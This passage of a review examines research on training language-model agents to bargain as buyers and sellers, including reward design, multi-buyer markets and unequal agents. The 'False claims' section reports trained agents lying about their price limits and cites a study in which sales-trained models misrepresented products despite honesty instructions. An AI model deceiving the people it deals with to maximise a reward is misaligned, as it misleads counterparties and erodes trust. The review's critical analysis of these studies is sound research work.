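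The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Its behaviour then changed in four phases:

1. **Greed (iterations 0–12).** The buyer discovered that lower prices earned more, and its opening offers fell sharply. Within the first few iterations it also almost stopped exceeding its budget.
2. **Deadlock (iterations 12–20).** Its opening offers became so low that the seller kept refusing. Negotiations grew longer and the share of deals fell to its lowest point. The average reward levelled off, because a few very cheap purchases made up for many failures.
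3. **Concession (iterations 20–30).** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and agreement recovered.
4. **Persuasion (iterations 30–60).** The opening offers fell again, but this time agreement stayed at about 90%.

Where a deal was possible, the average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826 over the full training run. The deadlock was temporary, probably because this seller refused bad offers. The dialogue agents of 2017, by contrast, had practised with a partner that gave in, and they kept repeating their demands.

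Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to increasingly skilful language. In their example, the trained buyer offers $10 for the cologne, then $25, then $30, which it calls its best offer, and the seller accepts. But the prices alone might have persuaded the seller, and the researchers did not test the same offers without the accompanying messages. The buyer opens by asking for a price of $10 and pleading a tight budget, which closely follows a sample message in its instructions. The seller also helped the buyer by naming $30 as its lowest price in its first reply.

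### Stronger and more hostile sellers

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 products it had not seen in training. The table compares the buyer with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training for bargaining and used a high level of reasoning.

| Seller | Trained buyer, reward | Trained buyer, deals | GPT-5.4 as buyer, reward | GPT-5.4 as buyer, deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as in training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 | 91.8% |
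| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.182 | 91.4% |
| Qwen, told to beg | 0.695 | 76.6% | 0.380 | 89.3% |
| Qwen, told to insult | 0.499 | 73.2% | 0.227 | 63.7% |
| Qwen, told not to yield | 0.117 | 40.0% | 0.026 | 6.6% |

(For GPT-5.4 against the last two sellers, the main text of the paper gives lower rewards, 0.126 and −0.001. The table uses the appendix, which also reports the deals.)

Against the familiar seller, training improved both the buyer's own result and the joint result. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 73.4% to 92.0%, and the buyer's share of the surplus in each deal rose from 24% to 84%. The seller's expected share of the possible gain, counting failed negotiations as zero, fell from about 56% to about 15%.

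When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer. But a quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations failed, compared with 9% when GPT-5.4 played both sides, so the two sides together did worse. This was the only test against a model the buyer hadn't trained with, because the hostile sellers were its training partner with an extra paragraph of instructions.

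Liu and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models did badly against the begging seller because of "artificial empathy", but their figures give this little support. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's reward only from 0.402 to 0.380, while it lowered the trained buyer's from 0.766 to 0.695.

### When imitation and reward pull in different directions

The training experiment in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* had two stages. The researchers first let another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiate with itself and trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate the results. They then used GRPO, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an unchanging opponent and the Qwen model sometimes buying and sometimes selling. The reward was

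R = 0.5 · F + 0.5 · E + 0.5 · K + S.

F is the share of messages that contained a readable command, and E is the share of those commands that worked. K measures consistency, such as whether the agent avoided accepting an offer worse than one it had already refused. S is the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Each term is at most 1, so the agent's own gain could contribute at most 1 of the 2.5 available points.

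Imitation and reinforcement learning had opposite effects, most clearly for the larger model as a seller. Against GPT-4.1, it closed 97.3% of the possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the sellers' share of the surplus to between 51% and 68%, depending on the model, the opponent and the item's price range. After reinforcement learning, the larger seller's share against GPT-4.1 was 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had before training. Reinforcement learning thus produced the bias towards closing deals mentioned earlier.

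This seller did better by closing deals than by holding out. If failed deals count as zero, it earned at most 0.493 · 0.68, or 0.34, of the possible surplus by holding out, and 0.990 · 0.402, or 0.40, by closing nearly every deal. Reinforcement learning increased the agent's own gain, as intended, and roughly doubled the number of completed trades.

The smaller model's results are harder to explain. Reinforcement learning was supposed to increase its gain, but as a buyer negotiating with GPT-4.1, its share of the surplus fell from 40.8% after imitation to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. It reached a deal in 69.8% of the possible cases after both stages. The points for format and consistency may have contributed to the drop, since a short negotiation leaves fewer opportunities to lose them.

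The researchers blame the reward, because walking away always earns S = 0 while a deal can earn more. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' reward also gave nothing for walking away, yet their buyer became much tougher. Compared with the two-stage project, Liu and colleagues used a larger model and probably a weaker practice seller, gave no points for good form, and left out the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time.

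A more convincing flaw is that the two-stage project did not penalize losses. A deal at a loss earned S = 0, the same as a sensible refusal. When no profitable deal with o3-mini was possible, the smaller seller accepted a loss in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' buyer lost a full point for exceeding its budget. It went over budget in 10.4% of test negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards.

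Reinforcement learning also undid a useful effect of imitation. Before training, the smaller buyer did very badly when its limit was low and there was little room to bargain. In the lowest fifth of cases, it kept only 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini, which it never trained with. Imitation raised this to 31.5%, which suggests the model had learned to scale its offers to the item rather than just copy particular prices.

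### Choosing whom to bargain with

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that faced three buyers at once. The seller had seven messages in total and could send at most three to any one buyer, so it had to decide how to divide them among the buyers. The buyers could not see one another's conversations. All three were frozen copies of a buyer that Liu and colleagues had trained in an earlier project.

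One buyer could pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and the third 100–115%, in random order. Each opened with an offer of 25–30% of the list price whatever its budget, so the opening offers gave nothing away. With cost C and list price L, the seller's reward for a deal was

min{ 1, (P − C)/(L − C) }.

The agent earned 0 if it made no sale and −1 if it went below its cost or broke the rules. Its reward was again its own surplus, except that a price above the list price earned nothing extra.

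The seller learned differently from the buyer. In the first 12 steps, it mainly learned not to sell below cost. From then until step 30, it closed more deals, at prices barely above cost and with whichever buyer was most willing to deal. After that, it raised its prices, and the share of its deals made with the richest buyer rose from about 56% to 97%. The trained buyers probably bargained too hard for the seller to start by demanding high prices.

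After training, the researchers ran two tests. One used the same conditions as training, and the other used five buyers, nine messages, random budgets, unrestricted opening offers and several versions of the buyer. The third column shows the seller's profit in completed deals as a share of the gap between cost and list price.

| Seller and test | Reward | Profit share in deals | Negotiations with a deal | Deals with the richest buyer |
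|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, three buyers | 0.580 | 70.0% | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, three buyers | 0.123 | 18.1% | 68.0% | 38.2% |
| Trained, five buyers | 0.540 | 77.0% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, five buyers | 0.400 | 42.1% | 95.1% | 46.5% |

With three buyers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all of them but sold to the richest only slightly more often than chance. The trained seller made more deals and almost always found the richest buyer. It was rewarded only for its own gain, but the joint surplus also rose, because an item creates the most value when it goes to whoever would pay the most for it.

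With five buyers the advantage shrank, and the trained seller failed to sell in 29.3% of negotiations. Most of these failures must have been avoidable, because GPT-5.1 sold in 95.1% of the same kind of negotiations, and walking away earned the seller nothing. The failures look more like a side effect of holding out, as with the tournament agents that waited until the deadline, than the "strategic selectivity" the researchers describe. Holding out was still worthwhile on average, since the trained seller earned 0.540 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.400.

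The joint surplus probably fell. If a sale to the richest buyer creates a surplus of 1 and a sale to anyone else creates x, the trained seller creates 0.707 · (0.707 + 0.293x) per negotiation and GPT-5.1 creates 0.951 · (0.465 + 0.535x). The trained seller creates more only if x is below about 0.19, meaning that a sale to the wrong buyer loses more than four-fifths of the value. With five buyers drawn from the same range of budgets, the second richest will seldom be that far behind.

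### False claims

A reward calculated from the price does not depend on what the agent says to get that price. The trained buyer told the seller that it could go no higher than $30 for the cologne, though paying $30 would have left $26 of its budget unspent. In the multi-buyer study, the trained seller told a buyer that it could not accept less than the list price of $34.99 for a pushchair bag that had cost the seller $18.75. It later sold the bag to the same buyer for $32.50. Neither study reports how often its agent made such false statements.

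People also bluff about their limits, and an experienced opponent will discount what they say, but lying about the goods is more serious. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured how often models lied about the goods after being trained to sell. The model wrote a single sales pitch, with no reply and no discussion of price, so the task was persuasion rather than bargaining.

The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One method trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. The other also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Neither method used GRPO. A separate model then compared pitches for new products with those products' descriptions and flagged misrepresentations.

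| Model | Training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the description did not mention the material. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

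El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but Qwen's rose most in relative terms while its sales hardly improved, so higher sales alone don't explain the rise in false claims. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, though this doesn't show that the false claims attracted them.

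The evidence is therefore modest, and it may not carry over to bargaining, where the customer can ask questions. It suggests that an instruction to be honest isn't enough when the reward depends only on sales. The −1 penalty for exceeding a budget worked very well. A designer could similarly penalise false statements about the agent's own limit, since the program knows that limit. Checking claims about the goods would require a judge like El and Zou's, which will sometimes be wrong.

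### Unequal agents

Renting and colleagues warn that better agents could make the rich richer, but this matters only if some agents bargain much better than others. In the tournament of untrained models, the buyer's average share of the surplus ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3.

Suppose o3 is selling an item for which the seller would accept as little as $60, and two customers would each pay up to $100. If each pair of agents split the $40 difference as they did on average in the tournament, the customer represented by Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay about $95 and the one represented by o3 about $87. The prices differ only because o3 bargains better as a buyer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes this as price discrimination, in which the seller uses the bargaining to find out how much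 each buyer will pay.

A weak agent can also lose its user money. When no profitable deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss as the seller in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 played both sides, the seller never accepted a loss. Liu and colleagues cite another study of transactions between agents, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), as finding similar problems in consumer markets, where agents exceeded budgets and made needless concessions. Larger models in that study often had more bargaining power.

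More expensive models are not always better negotiators. At the time of the tournament, DeepSeek-V3 cost about a seventh as much per word as GPT-4.1 and captured slightly more of the surplus as a buyer (35.1% against 34.1%). Smaller models can also beat much larger ones, as the trained Qwen buyer did. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, that buyer earned 0.408, while the same model without the training averaged −0.274 and exceeded its budget in about a third of the negotiations. Two customers running models of the same size at about the same cost could therefore get very different prices.

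Special training could widen the gap between firms and individuals, because firms can more easily afford it. Walmart already uses automated negotiation to sign binding contracts with thousands of smaller suppliers, according to the multi-buyer study. But once somebody has trained a good agent, copying it costs little, so a consumer organisation could offer one to everybody. These experiments show that unequal agents get unequal results, which supports the first half of the warning by Renting and colleagues. None of them involved users with different incomes, so they don't support the claim that the rich would gain most.

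Equal access to tough agents wouldn't prevent lost deals. In the test with three buyers, both sides had learned to maximise their own gain, and nothing like Advantage Alignment had been used to encourage reciprocity. A profitable sale was always possible because one of the buyers could pay at least the list price, but Liu and colleagues found that 17% of the negotiations ended without one.
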